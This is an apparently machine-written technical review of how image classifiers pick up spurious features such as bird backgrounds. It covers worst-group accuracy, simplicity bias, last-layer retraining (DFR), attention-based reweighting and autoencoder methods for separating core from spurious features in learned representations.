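# Separating core from spurious features in learned representations and predicting from the core features alone

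## Core features, spurious features and what training data can tell apart

In a neural network image classifier, an encoder turns the image x into a vector z = f(x), called the representation, and a head turns that vector into a prediction. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the representation has 2,048 coordinates. Most heads are linear. With two labels, a linear head computes w·z + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and outputs one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the encoder and head together to minimize the average loss on the training images.

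The average loss does not depend on why a property of the image correlates with the label. The shape of a bird's bill and feet is a core feature for the label "waterbird" because it determines the label and keeps predicting it when the data distribution changes. Water in the background is a spurious feature, or shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data because of where people photograph waterbirds, but it may not do so elsewhere. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier that detects the drain scores well on that dataset but worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

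Trained encoders usually represent both core and spurious features, so a line of research tries to split the representation into a core part and a spurious part and predict from the core part alone. How well this can work depends on which combinations of label and spurious feature occur in the training data. Researchers therefore sort the data into groups of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. For example, if the labels are waterbird and landbird and the spurious feature is a water or land background, there are four groups. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so these are the majority groups, and waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups.

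Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the corresponding loss with the standard training loss. If L_g is the average loss in group g and p_g is that group's share of the training data, standard training minimizes the sum of p_g · L_g over all groups, while the worst-group loss is the largest L_g. A group with 1% of the training data gets only 1% of the weight in the sum, but it can determine the worst-group loss by itself.

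### Waterbirds, CelebA and Dominoes

Most of the experiments in this field use a handful of datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. The set is small, with 4,795 training images:

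| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the four counts in an order that would make landbirds on water the smallest group. The table instead follows the dataset's creators, who count the 56 images as waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type appear on each background, so even the combinations that are rare in training have enough images to measure.

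CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (less than 1%) show blond men.

The third dataset is artificial. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class is a zero joined to a car, and every image in the other is a one joined to a truck. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) named such pairs Dominoes and added a version with coats and dresses in place of the vehicles. In training, the two halves predict the label equally well. At test time, the experimenters pair the digits at random with the other halves and let the label follow the photograph or garment. The digit is spurious only because the experimenters chose to make it so, and a network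 could not learn this from the training images alone.

### One hundred bird images

A small version of Waterbirds shows the difficulty. Take 100 training images in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 50 | 0 |
| Landbird | 0 | 50 |

The rules "classify by bird" and "classify by background" both make no errors on these images. More training images or a held-out validation set from the same source would not help distinguish them, since the two rules would agree on those images too. Lee and colleagues describe this situation using the set of all predictors whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε. Here both rules belong to the set even at ε = 0.

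Adding one labeled image of a waterbird on land to the training data would show which rule is wrong, because the bird rule outputs "waterbird" and the background rule outputs "landbird". Without the label, the image would show only that the rules disagree.

One image is enough to choose between these two rules, but not among all the rules that use the same two features. Without labeled examples of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, four rules fit the data: go by the bird, go by the background, output "waterbird" only when both features indicate it, or output "waterbird" when either does. A labeled waterbird on land eliminates the background rule and the "both" rule. Eliminating the "either" rule as well requires a labeled landbird on water.

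When the off-diagonal cells are empty, the correlation between label and spurious feature is complete. Lee and colleagues made completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA by deleting the minority groups from the training data. The original datasets have an incomplete correlation, which in the small example means something like this:

| Group | Images | Accuracy of bird rule | Accuracy of background rule |
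|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 48 | 100% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| All images | 100 | 100% | 95% |

The background rule is 95% accurate on average but gets every minority image wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The training data now favor the bird rule, but only by five images in a hundred. If a network could recognize birds with at most 94% accuracy, the background rule would have the lower average error, and standard training might therefore keep it.

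A large network can also fit the five images by memorizing them. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the standard way until it classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. The network had fitted the minority images in the training set without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

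Worst-group accuracy falls much further when the training data contains no minority-group examples. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when background and bird were unrelated, 73.8% when they matched in 95% of images and 38.4% when they always matched. Better pretraining has not removed the problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, a May 2026 paper, a standard-trained version of CLIP, an encoder pretrained on images with captions, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% at 95% correlation and 18.7% at complete correlation.

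### Why standard training favors the easier feature

If two rules fit equally well, training could produce either or a mixture, but it tends to produce the simpler one. This is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues trained four image networks on their digit-and-vehicle pairs, then swapped the digits or the photographs at random. Swapping the photographs had no effect on the predictions, while swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs were usable too, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

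In another of their experiments, the easy feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, while several harder features predicted it perfectly. In the harder features, the two classes alternate across seven bands of values. The networks still relied on the easy feature alone and stayed at about 95% accuracy on test data. With that feature removed, they learned the harder ones and reached 100%.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how this can happen in a two-layer network. Their inputs are strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two entries differ. Neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry, x₃, equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. They train the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random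 batches of examples.

The weight on x₃ grows first, at an exponential rate. The weights that encode the core feature grow by a similar factor at each step, but their initial updates are smaller by a factor of about √d. By the time they might catch up, the network already classifies the majority examples with a wide margin, so the loss on those examples is almost flat and little gradient remains for learning the core feature. If λ shrinks quickly enough as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as many samples as would be enough to learn the core feature if x₃ were absent. If λ is held constant, the minority examples keep a large loss, which limits the growth of the spurious weight. In simulations, some neurons then learned the core feature after about 500 steps while others kept the spurious one, but there is no full proof of this behavior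 yet.

The amount of data matters as well, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate how much. They treat learning as compression. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits per training label to make up for its poor predictions, so with N examples the total is L + N·D. The bird rule has the larger L and the background rule the larger D. The bird rule becomes the cheaper of the two once N exceeds

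(L_bird − L_background) / (D_background − D_bird).

In the table with five minority images, a predictor that uses only the background needs about 0.29 extra bits per label, and a perfect bird rule needs none. If the bird rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description only beyond roughly 3,500 images. Under complete correlation both values of D are zero, so no amount of data favors the bird rule. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on colored digits, and the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. They also found that more data can also do harm when the core feature leaves some labels unexplained, because a large enough dataset leads the network to use complex spurious cues that explain the rest.

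Simplicity bias is a tendency that depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimizer that learns different features at a more even pace, on digits with a spurious pixel added. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives, in its own model, that training on the whole dataset at once favors shortcuts, while training on small random batches favors core features. This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which small-batch training ends at the shortcut, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Neither shows what a large network will do on photographs.

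### Present, separable, known to be core

A classifier that relies on the background may fail for three reasons, each of which needs a different repair. The representation may lack the core information. It may contain that information but make it hard to separate from the background. Or it may separate the two cleanly, but nothing identifies which is core.

Researchers check whether core information is present by freezing the encoder and fitting a new linear head on group-balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Dominoes networks whose worst-group accuracy was 0%. Even when the core and spurious features had been completely correlated in training, the new head could predict the garment, or a second digit used in its place, with high accuracy. The exception was the hardest pairing, digits with CIFAR photographs, which required at least a few minority images in training. Retraining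 the last layer, the simplest repair, depends on the core information being present.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows that an encoder can keep a distinction that training requires but lose part of one that a spurious feature makes unnecessary. Du paired photographs from four classes with digits, so that each digit appeared with only one vehicle class and one animal class. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with automobiles and cats. A network could therefore use the digit to tell automobiles from trucks and needed the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals. When Du broke the link between digits and classes, accuracy fell to 49.24%. A new head raised it to 68.12%, still well below the 87.75% achieved by a network trained on the photographs alone. The original network still told vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time.

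The evidence is still changing. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines Shah and colleagues' original pairs and reports that networks generally do respond to the photograph, based on their top-ranked spectral components. Unchanged predictions are therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent from the network.

A representation can contain information that is hard to isolate. Let β be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let g be +1 for water and −1 for land, and suppose the representation has two coordinates, z₁ = β + g and z₂ = β − g. This representation is entangled, meaning that each coordinate carries both bird and background. Deleting either coordinate leaves a mixture, but the sum z₁ + z₂ = 2β recovers the bird exactly. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan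 and colleagues (2023) found a similar obstacle in real encoders. A linear head could predict both bird type and background well, but deleting individual coordinates did not cleanly remove the background, even though the researchers knew exactly which pixels were background.

The same two coordinates show why a separable representation is not enough. In the 100 images with empty off-diagonal cells, β always equals g, so z₂ is 0 and giving it weight does not improve a head's fit to those images. For a waterbird on land, z₁ is 0 and the whole signal lies in z₂, which the head does not use. Separating the representation into one coordinate for β and one for g would not change this, because the two coordinates would be identical on the training images.

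Identifying the core feature requires something beyond those labels. A labeled minority image or a record of each image's background could help, or a person could inspect which pixels each candidate classifier responds to, as Lee and colleagues suggest. Another option is to make an assumption, such as that the spurious feature is the simpler one, which is often true but not guaranteed. Without any of these, the core feature is not identifiable, meaning that no method could recover it from the available data and the stated assumptions. Even when the training set contains minority images, the core feature can provably remain undetermined if nobody has recorded the groups.

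## Reweighting a frozen encoder: last-layer retraining and attention pooling

Collecting a small set of labeled images in which the background does not predict the label can make the core feature identifiable. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues in 2022, uses such a set to replace the model's head after standard training, leaving the encoder unchanged.

### Refitting the last layer

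DFR starts with standard training on the full training set, which requires no group labels. It then discards the head and freezes the encoder, so that every image x has a fixed vector z = f(x). From a held-out set with group labels, it keeps all the images in the smallest group and draws the same number at random from each of the others. It rescales each coordinate of z to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this balanced set, and fits a new linear head. It repeats the draw and the fit ten times and averages the weights, to use more of the held-out images.

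For Waterbirds the balanced set has about 500 images, while z has 2,048 coordinates. With so many more coordinates than images, many heads can fit the set perfectly, including some that rely on accidents of those 500 images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fit the head by logistic regression with an L1 penalty. With n images and labels yᵢ equal to +1 or −1, the head minimizes

(1/n) · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + α · Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

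The first term is the average logistic loss, and the second is α times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Moving a weight away from zero in either direction adds α per unit to the penalty, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless the move reduces the loss faster than that. A penalty on squared weights would be almost flat near zero, so it would leave most weights small but not zero. DFR tunes only the penalty strength. The experimenters fit heads on half of the held-out data, pick the strength with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on all the held-out data. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 86.0% instead of 88.3% on CelebA.

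The penalty does not favor core features, however. In the bird example without the rescaling, the two entangled coordinates are z₁ = β + g and z₂ = β − g. Only z₁ is nonzero when bird and background match, and only z₂ is nonzero when they conflict. If 95% of the images match, increasing the weight on z₂ from zero reduces the loss at a rate of only 0.05. With α = 0.1, the penalty grows faster than that, so the weight stays at zero and the head has no signal for a waterbird on land. On balanced data the rate is 0.5 for both coordinates, and both weights settle at about 1.1. The score is then 1.1·z₁ + 1.1·z₂ = 2.2β, which does not depend on the background.

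Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The main competitor was group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimizing the worst-group loss, which requires group labels for the whole training set. The worst-group accuracies were as follows:

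| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO on three of the four datasets while using group labels only for the held-out images. But average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

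The new head works better when it is fitted to images the encoder has not trained on. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% when the experimenters drew the balanced set from the encoder's own training data. It was 89.0% when they removed the blond men from the encoder's training data and used them only to fit the head. An encoder produces different vectors for minority images it has already fitted than for new ones, so a head fitted to the old vectors transfers poorly.

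### What the encoder has already learned

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether their Waterbirds encoders had learned the core feature by putting the birds on a plain gray background. The network trained with bird type and background completely correlated had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and reached 94% on the gray ones. It had learned to recognize the birds, but the background outweighed them. Its score for a full image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up in the last layer, changing the weights there can remove the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

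Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare encoders trained in several ways, fitting a balanced head to each. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for standard training and 90.6% for group DRO. With new heads, it was 91.1% for standard training and 90% for group DRO. Across all their datasets, no specialized training method beat standard training by more than one or two points after the head was refitted. DFR also could not improve the best group DRO networks, except on a satellite dataset where the held-out images were more recent than the training images. Group DRO's advantage apparently came from a better last layer rather than a better encoder.

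The choice of encoder and its pretraining mattered much more. ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on a broad collection of photographs, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after standard training and DFR. Networks with the best average accuracy on the training distribution generally also had the best worst-group accuracy after DFR. Chest X-rays were an exception. There, the original network was hard to improve with a new head, possibly because it already weighted its features well.

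Much of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining, which is a weakness of the dataset as a test. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, reached 88.2% with a new head and no encoder training on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt reached 94% without such training and 94.3% with it. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the encoder from scratch on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, DFR reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has far more images, it reached 85.0% without pretraining.

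### Where a new head is not enough

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested DFR on classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, 46% of the benign images show a colored patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

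| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% on the group that was worst before retraining. But after retraining the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. For both malignant and benign lesions, the new head is also more accurate on images with patches than on those without, although a head that ignored patches should be about equally accurate on both. One possible explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones, so the head could tell malignant from benign by the kind of patch.

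The L1 penalty had set 96% of the head's weights to zero for the skin images and 65% for Waterbirds. Le and colleagues then used heat maps to see which parts of an image activated individual coordinates. Some coordinates responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and DFR mostly kept the former and discarded the latter. It also kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one. Heat maps are an imperfect guide, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. A mixed coordinate can still be useful if other coordinates cancel its spurious part, but here the patch changes how the coordinate responds to the lesion, which a weighted sum cannot easily undo.

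Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They trained small networks on strings of +1 and −1 in which separate entries carried the core and spurious features. The neurons divided into two largely separate groups, one for each feature, and retraining the last layer worked by shrinking the weights on the spurious group. The inputs made this separation easier because the two features never shared an entry, and Qiu and colleagues note that real data may not separate them so cleanly. In image networks, they fitted one head to the core feature and another to the spurious one, and few neurons had large weights in both. But a neuron that responds to both features can still have a large weight in only one head, so this is weaker evidence of separation.

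Some of the damage may occur before the last layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning in vision networks is spread over the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the core one. A new last layer cannot restore core features that the deep layers have lost. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fit the head to features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

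Kirichenko and colleagues had found a similar limit in networks trained on ImageNet, which tend to classify by texture. On images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes, ResNet-50 classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new head to images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

Retraining more layers on the balanced set is also difficult because the set is so small. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.6%. A better method would recover core information from the frozen encoder with relatively few new weights.

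### Average pooling and the Core Effect Percentage

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of the entanglement to a single operation just before the head. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of feature maps, also called channels. Each map is a grid of numbers, and each position in the grid corresponds roughly to a region of the image. Global average pooling then replaces each map by its mean. If A[j, h, w] is the value of map j at row h and column w, and the grid has H rows and W columns, coordinate j of the representation is

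z[j] = Σₕ Σ_w (1/(H·W)) · A[j, h, w].

To measure entanglement before and after this step, Chew and Wang define the Core Effect Percentage (CEP). They replace the core part of an image with the core part of another image, leave the spurious part alone and record how much an output F of the network changes. Then they do the reverse:

E_core(x) = ‖F(x) − F(x with another core part)‖₁

E_spu(x) = ‖F(x) − F(x with another spurious part)‖₁

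CEP = average over x of [E_core(x) / (E_core(x) + E_spu(x))] × 100%.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, and F can be a feature map, a coordinate of the representation or the final prediction. A CEP near 100% means the output depends almost entirely on the core part, a CEP near 0% means it depends almost entirely on the spurious part, and a CEP near 50% means it depends on both about equally. In the bird example, z₁ = β + g has a CEP of 50%, because switching either the bird or the background changes it by 2. z₂ also has a CEP of 50%, but z₁ + z₂ has a CEP of 100%. A linear head can therefore still predict well from a representation with a low CEP in every coordinate, so the CEP of the prediction is more informative.

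The experiments used a ten-class version of Dominoes in which each image has a digit above a photograph, and the digit matched the photograph's class in about 95% of training images. The two parts are easy to swap because they occupy separate halves of the image. After standard training, most of the 512 feature maps had a CEP near 50%, which means that individual channels mixed the two features. Positions within the maps often had values close to 0% or 100%, so the features were still separated by location.

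Average pooling discards the location. Suppose that a map has the value 4 where the digit is and 2 where the photograph is. Its mean is 3. Another image, with 2 at the digit and 4 at the photograph, also has a mean of 3, and the head receives the same number for both. It could tell the two images apart only if other maps mixed the features in different proportions. The CEP of the predictions indicates how far DFR can exploit such differences:

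| Method | CEP of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra layer in the head | 83.0% |
| DFR with the last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | 95.2% |
| Standard training on data with uninformative digits | 95.6% |

### Replacing the average with attention

Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) keeps DFR's first step, standard training of the whole network. It then removes the average pooling and puts a small attention module in its place. The experimenters train this module and a new head together on balanced data, with the convolutional layers frozen. In simplified form, the fixed factor 1/(H·W) becomes a weight that depends on the image:

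z[j] = Σₕ Σ_w a[j, h, w] · A[j, h, w], where a = f_att(A).

In the example with values 4 and 2, a weight of 0 on the digit and 1 on the photograph gives 2, the photograph's value. The weights have to depend on the image because birds, unlike the photographs in Dominoes, do not always appear in the same place.

The full module uses the attention operation familiar from transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Arrange the feature maps as a matrix A with one row per location, so that each row lists the values of all d maps at that location. The module also has k learned vectors of length d, called queries, which form the rows of a matrix Q. The basic operation is

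Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

When K and V are both A, the product QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each query. The softmax function turns a query's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and multiplying by V gives the weighted average of the rows. DAR runs several copies of this operation in parallel. Copy t first multiplies its inputs by its own learned matrices,

copyₜ = Attention(Q·W_Qᵗ, K·W_Kᵗ, V·W_Vᵗ),

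where d in the square root is now the length of the shortened vectors. The module joins the copies' outputs side by side and multiplies them by another learned matrix. If M(Q, K, V) stands for the result, the whole calculation is

Q′ = M(Q, A, A), H = M(Q′, A, A), z = the average of the k rows of H.

The first pass adapts the queries to the image, and the second uses the adapted queries to collect features from it. The learned matrices also let the module recombine channels, which the simplified formula leaves out. Chew and Wang omit the position codes that transformers usually add, so that the weights depend on what is at a location and not on where it is.

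DAR has more new weights than DFR, but that alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The version of DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer has more trainable weights than DAR, and it did worse both in CEP and in accuracy on Spuco-Animals, a dataset of birds and dogs with misleading backgrounds.

Chew and Wang compared accuracy on six datasets, using a ResNet-18 without pretraining. They report average accuracy over all images in minority groups, not worst-group accuracy. They also changed the group sizes in Waterbirds and CelebA, so these numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones. The last column gives the best result from three baselines that use group labels for the training data: group DRO, reweighting the groups, and subsampling them to equal size.

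| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | DAR | Best group-aware baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% (group DRO) |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 98.8% (subsampling) |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 76.7% (group DRO) |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.4% (reweighting) |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% (group DRO) |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% (group DRO) |

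Spawrious contains computer-generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes, and UrbanCars has several spurious features at once. DAR beat DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On Waterbirds, all three group-aware baselines beat DAR. Subsampling was also slightly ahead of DAR on Spawrious, and DAR and group DRO were nearly tied on Dominoes. Both of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

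The Dominoes results also show that a model can rely on the core feature without classifying it well. DAR's predictions depended on the photograph almost as much as those of a network trained with uninformative digits, but DAR still got 21% of minority images wrong. Most of those errors probably occur because the frozen encoder is not very good at recognizing the photographs. Chew and Wang found that both DFR and DAR improved when they trained the encoder with a loss designed to make it learn more features.

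If the explanation based on location is right, DAR should lose its advantage when the two features occupy the same pixels. Chew and Wang tested this with colored handwritten digits, where shape is the core feature and color is the spurious one. Every pixel that reveals the shape also shows the color, so selecting locations cannot separate the two. DAR performed about as well as DFR on these images. CelebA is an intermediate case, because hair and the facial features that indicate gender overlap only partly, and DAR's gain there was the smallest of the six.

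### What the balanced data supply

The labels and the balance of the data determine which feature DAR's attention module extracts, because the module has no built-in bias toward core features. When Chew and Wang trained the same module to predict the digit in Dominoes instead of the photograph, its predictions had a CEP of 6.1%. They used a balanced set of 1,000 images for each dataset.

In a balanced set, half the waterbirds and half the landbirds are on water, so a head that used only the background would do no better than chance. Fitting the head to such a set helps even when the encoder's training data had no minority images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on digits whose color always matched the label, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Fitting a new head to digits with random colors raised it to 77.3%.

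Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on only the balanced held-out images, without the original training set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. On these two datasets, a pretrained network and a few hundred balanced images were enough to achieve most of DFR's improvement over standard training.

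Earlier experiments had suggested that a new head might help even if the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that a network maps its training images into tight clusters dominated by the majority groups and that fresh images undo the effect. The clusters did not form even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

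They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy declined as the groups approached equal size.

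Hill and colleagues also explain how some methods succeed without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, weights each held-out image in proportion to exp(−γ·p), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. Suppose γ is 4, and p is 0.95 for a typical waterbird on water and 0.2 for one on land. The image on land then gets about 20 times the weight, which would roughly offset the 19-to-1 imbalance among waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set. The method balances the groups indirectly, and only if the held-out data contain some minority images and the original network does badly on them. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods that avoid group labels in training still use them to tune their settings.

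Building a balanced set requires knowing what the spurious feature is, or having a good substitute for that knowledge. The set is also balanced only with respect to that feature. If its waterbirds are equally common on land and water but are usually photographed from farther away than its landbirds, the size of the bird in the image still predicts the label, and training on the set won't teach a new head or an attention module to ignore it.

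## Splits trained with a label for the spurious feature: bird backgrounds and answer length

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) uses group labels to choose the images on which it fits a new head. If every training example has a label for the spurious feature, that label can also be a training target. One part of the representation is trained to predict the core feature and another part to predict the spurious one, and a classifier can then use only the first part. Darbinyan and colleagues tried this with bird backgrounds, and *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tried it with the length of chatbot answers. Length is the harder case because a good answer sometimes has to be long, whereas the background doesn't affect whether a bird is a waterbird.

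### Sorting the existing coordinates

The simplest split sorts the coordinates an encoder already has into core and spurious ones. Darbinyan and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with three frozen encoders: a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a larger network called RegNetY with 7,392 coordinates, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. A segmentation program marked which pixels of each training image belonged to the bird. The researchers then used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the value of a coordinate, and gave coordinate i the score

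sᵢ = (mean absolute contribution of bird pixels) − (mean absolute contribution of background pixels),

averaged over the training images. A coordinate with a high score responds mostly to the bird. They kept only the highest-scoring coordinates and fitted a linear classifier to them.

They also repeated the procedure after applying a random rotation to the representation. Each new coordinate is then a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, but if some of the original coordinates specialized in birds or backgrounds, the new ones no longer do. Selection should therefore work worse after the rotation if the encoder's own axes line up with the two features. The worst-group accuracies were as follows, with the number of coordinates kept in parentheses:

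| | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Highest-scoring coordinates | 67.7% (100) | 88.0% (350) | 88.6% (700) |
| Highest-scoring after rotation | 55.8% (300) | 85.6% (350) | 89.2% (700) |

On ResNet-50, selection helped before the rotation but not after it, so this encoder's axes line up with the features to some degree. DINOv2 showed no such alignment. Its scores varied less from one coordinate to the next, and keeping only the top 100 coordinates reduced worst-group accuracy to 79.8%. The RegNetY result is less clear, because selection beat the baseline by about two points even after the rotation. Part of that gain may come from having fewer coordinates, which makes overfitting less likely.

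### A linear autoencoder with three parts

If the original axes line up only partly with the features, another set of axes might do better. Darbinyan and colleagues looked for one with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that turns an input into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. The input here is the frozen representation z, and both steps are linear. The code has three parts, z_label, z_back and z_rest, whose lengths add up to the length of z. One linear classifier predicts the type of bird from z_label, and another predicts the background from z_back. The decoder combines all three parts into a reconstruction ẑ. Training minimizes

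L = CE(bird) + CE + 10 · ‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 · HSIC(z_label, z_back).

The two CE terms are cross-entropy losses, the usual measure of classifier error. They train the encoder to put bird information in z_label and background information in z_back. The third term, the reconstruction error, keeps the encoder from discarding everything the two classifiers do not need. The leftover information, such as the bird's pose, can go in z_rest.

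These three terms alone would not separate the features, since z_label could predict the bird perfectly and still contain a copy of the background. The last term, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), penalizes this kind of overlap. It compares images in pairs. Let K_ij be the similarity of images i and j according to z_label and M_ij their similarity according to z_back. After subtracting the row and column averages from both tables of similarities, the criterion for n images is

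HSIC = (1/n²) · Σᵢⱼ K_ij · M_ij.

HSIC is large when pairs of examples that are alike in one part also tend to be alike in the other, and near zero when similarity in one part doesn't predict similarity in the other. If each part is a single number and the similarity between two values is their product, HSIC is the squared covariance. With more flexible measures of similarity, it also detects curved relationships that covariance would miss.

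### Equal groups before independence

In the Waterbirds training set, bird and background are correlated, so a perfect split would have a high HSIC. Take the earlier example of 100 images with five in minority groups (β and g are again +1 for waterbirds and water, and −1 otherwise). If z_label were exactly β and z_back exactly g, their covariance would be 0.9 and the HSIC 0.81. Training could avoid the penalty by mixing the features again. For example, β − 0.9g has almost no covariance with g in these images:

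| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Landbird | −1.9 | −0.1 |

The coordinate meant to hold only the core feature now also contains the background with its sign reversed. On that coordinate, a waterbird on water and a landbird on land differ by only 0.2, whereas β alone would separate them by 2, so a little noise could make the classifier confuse them.

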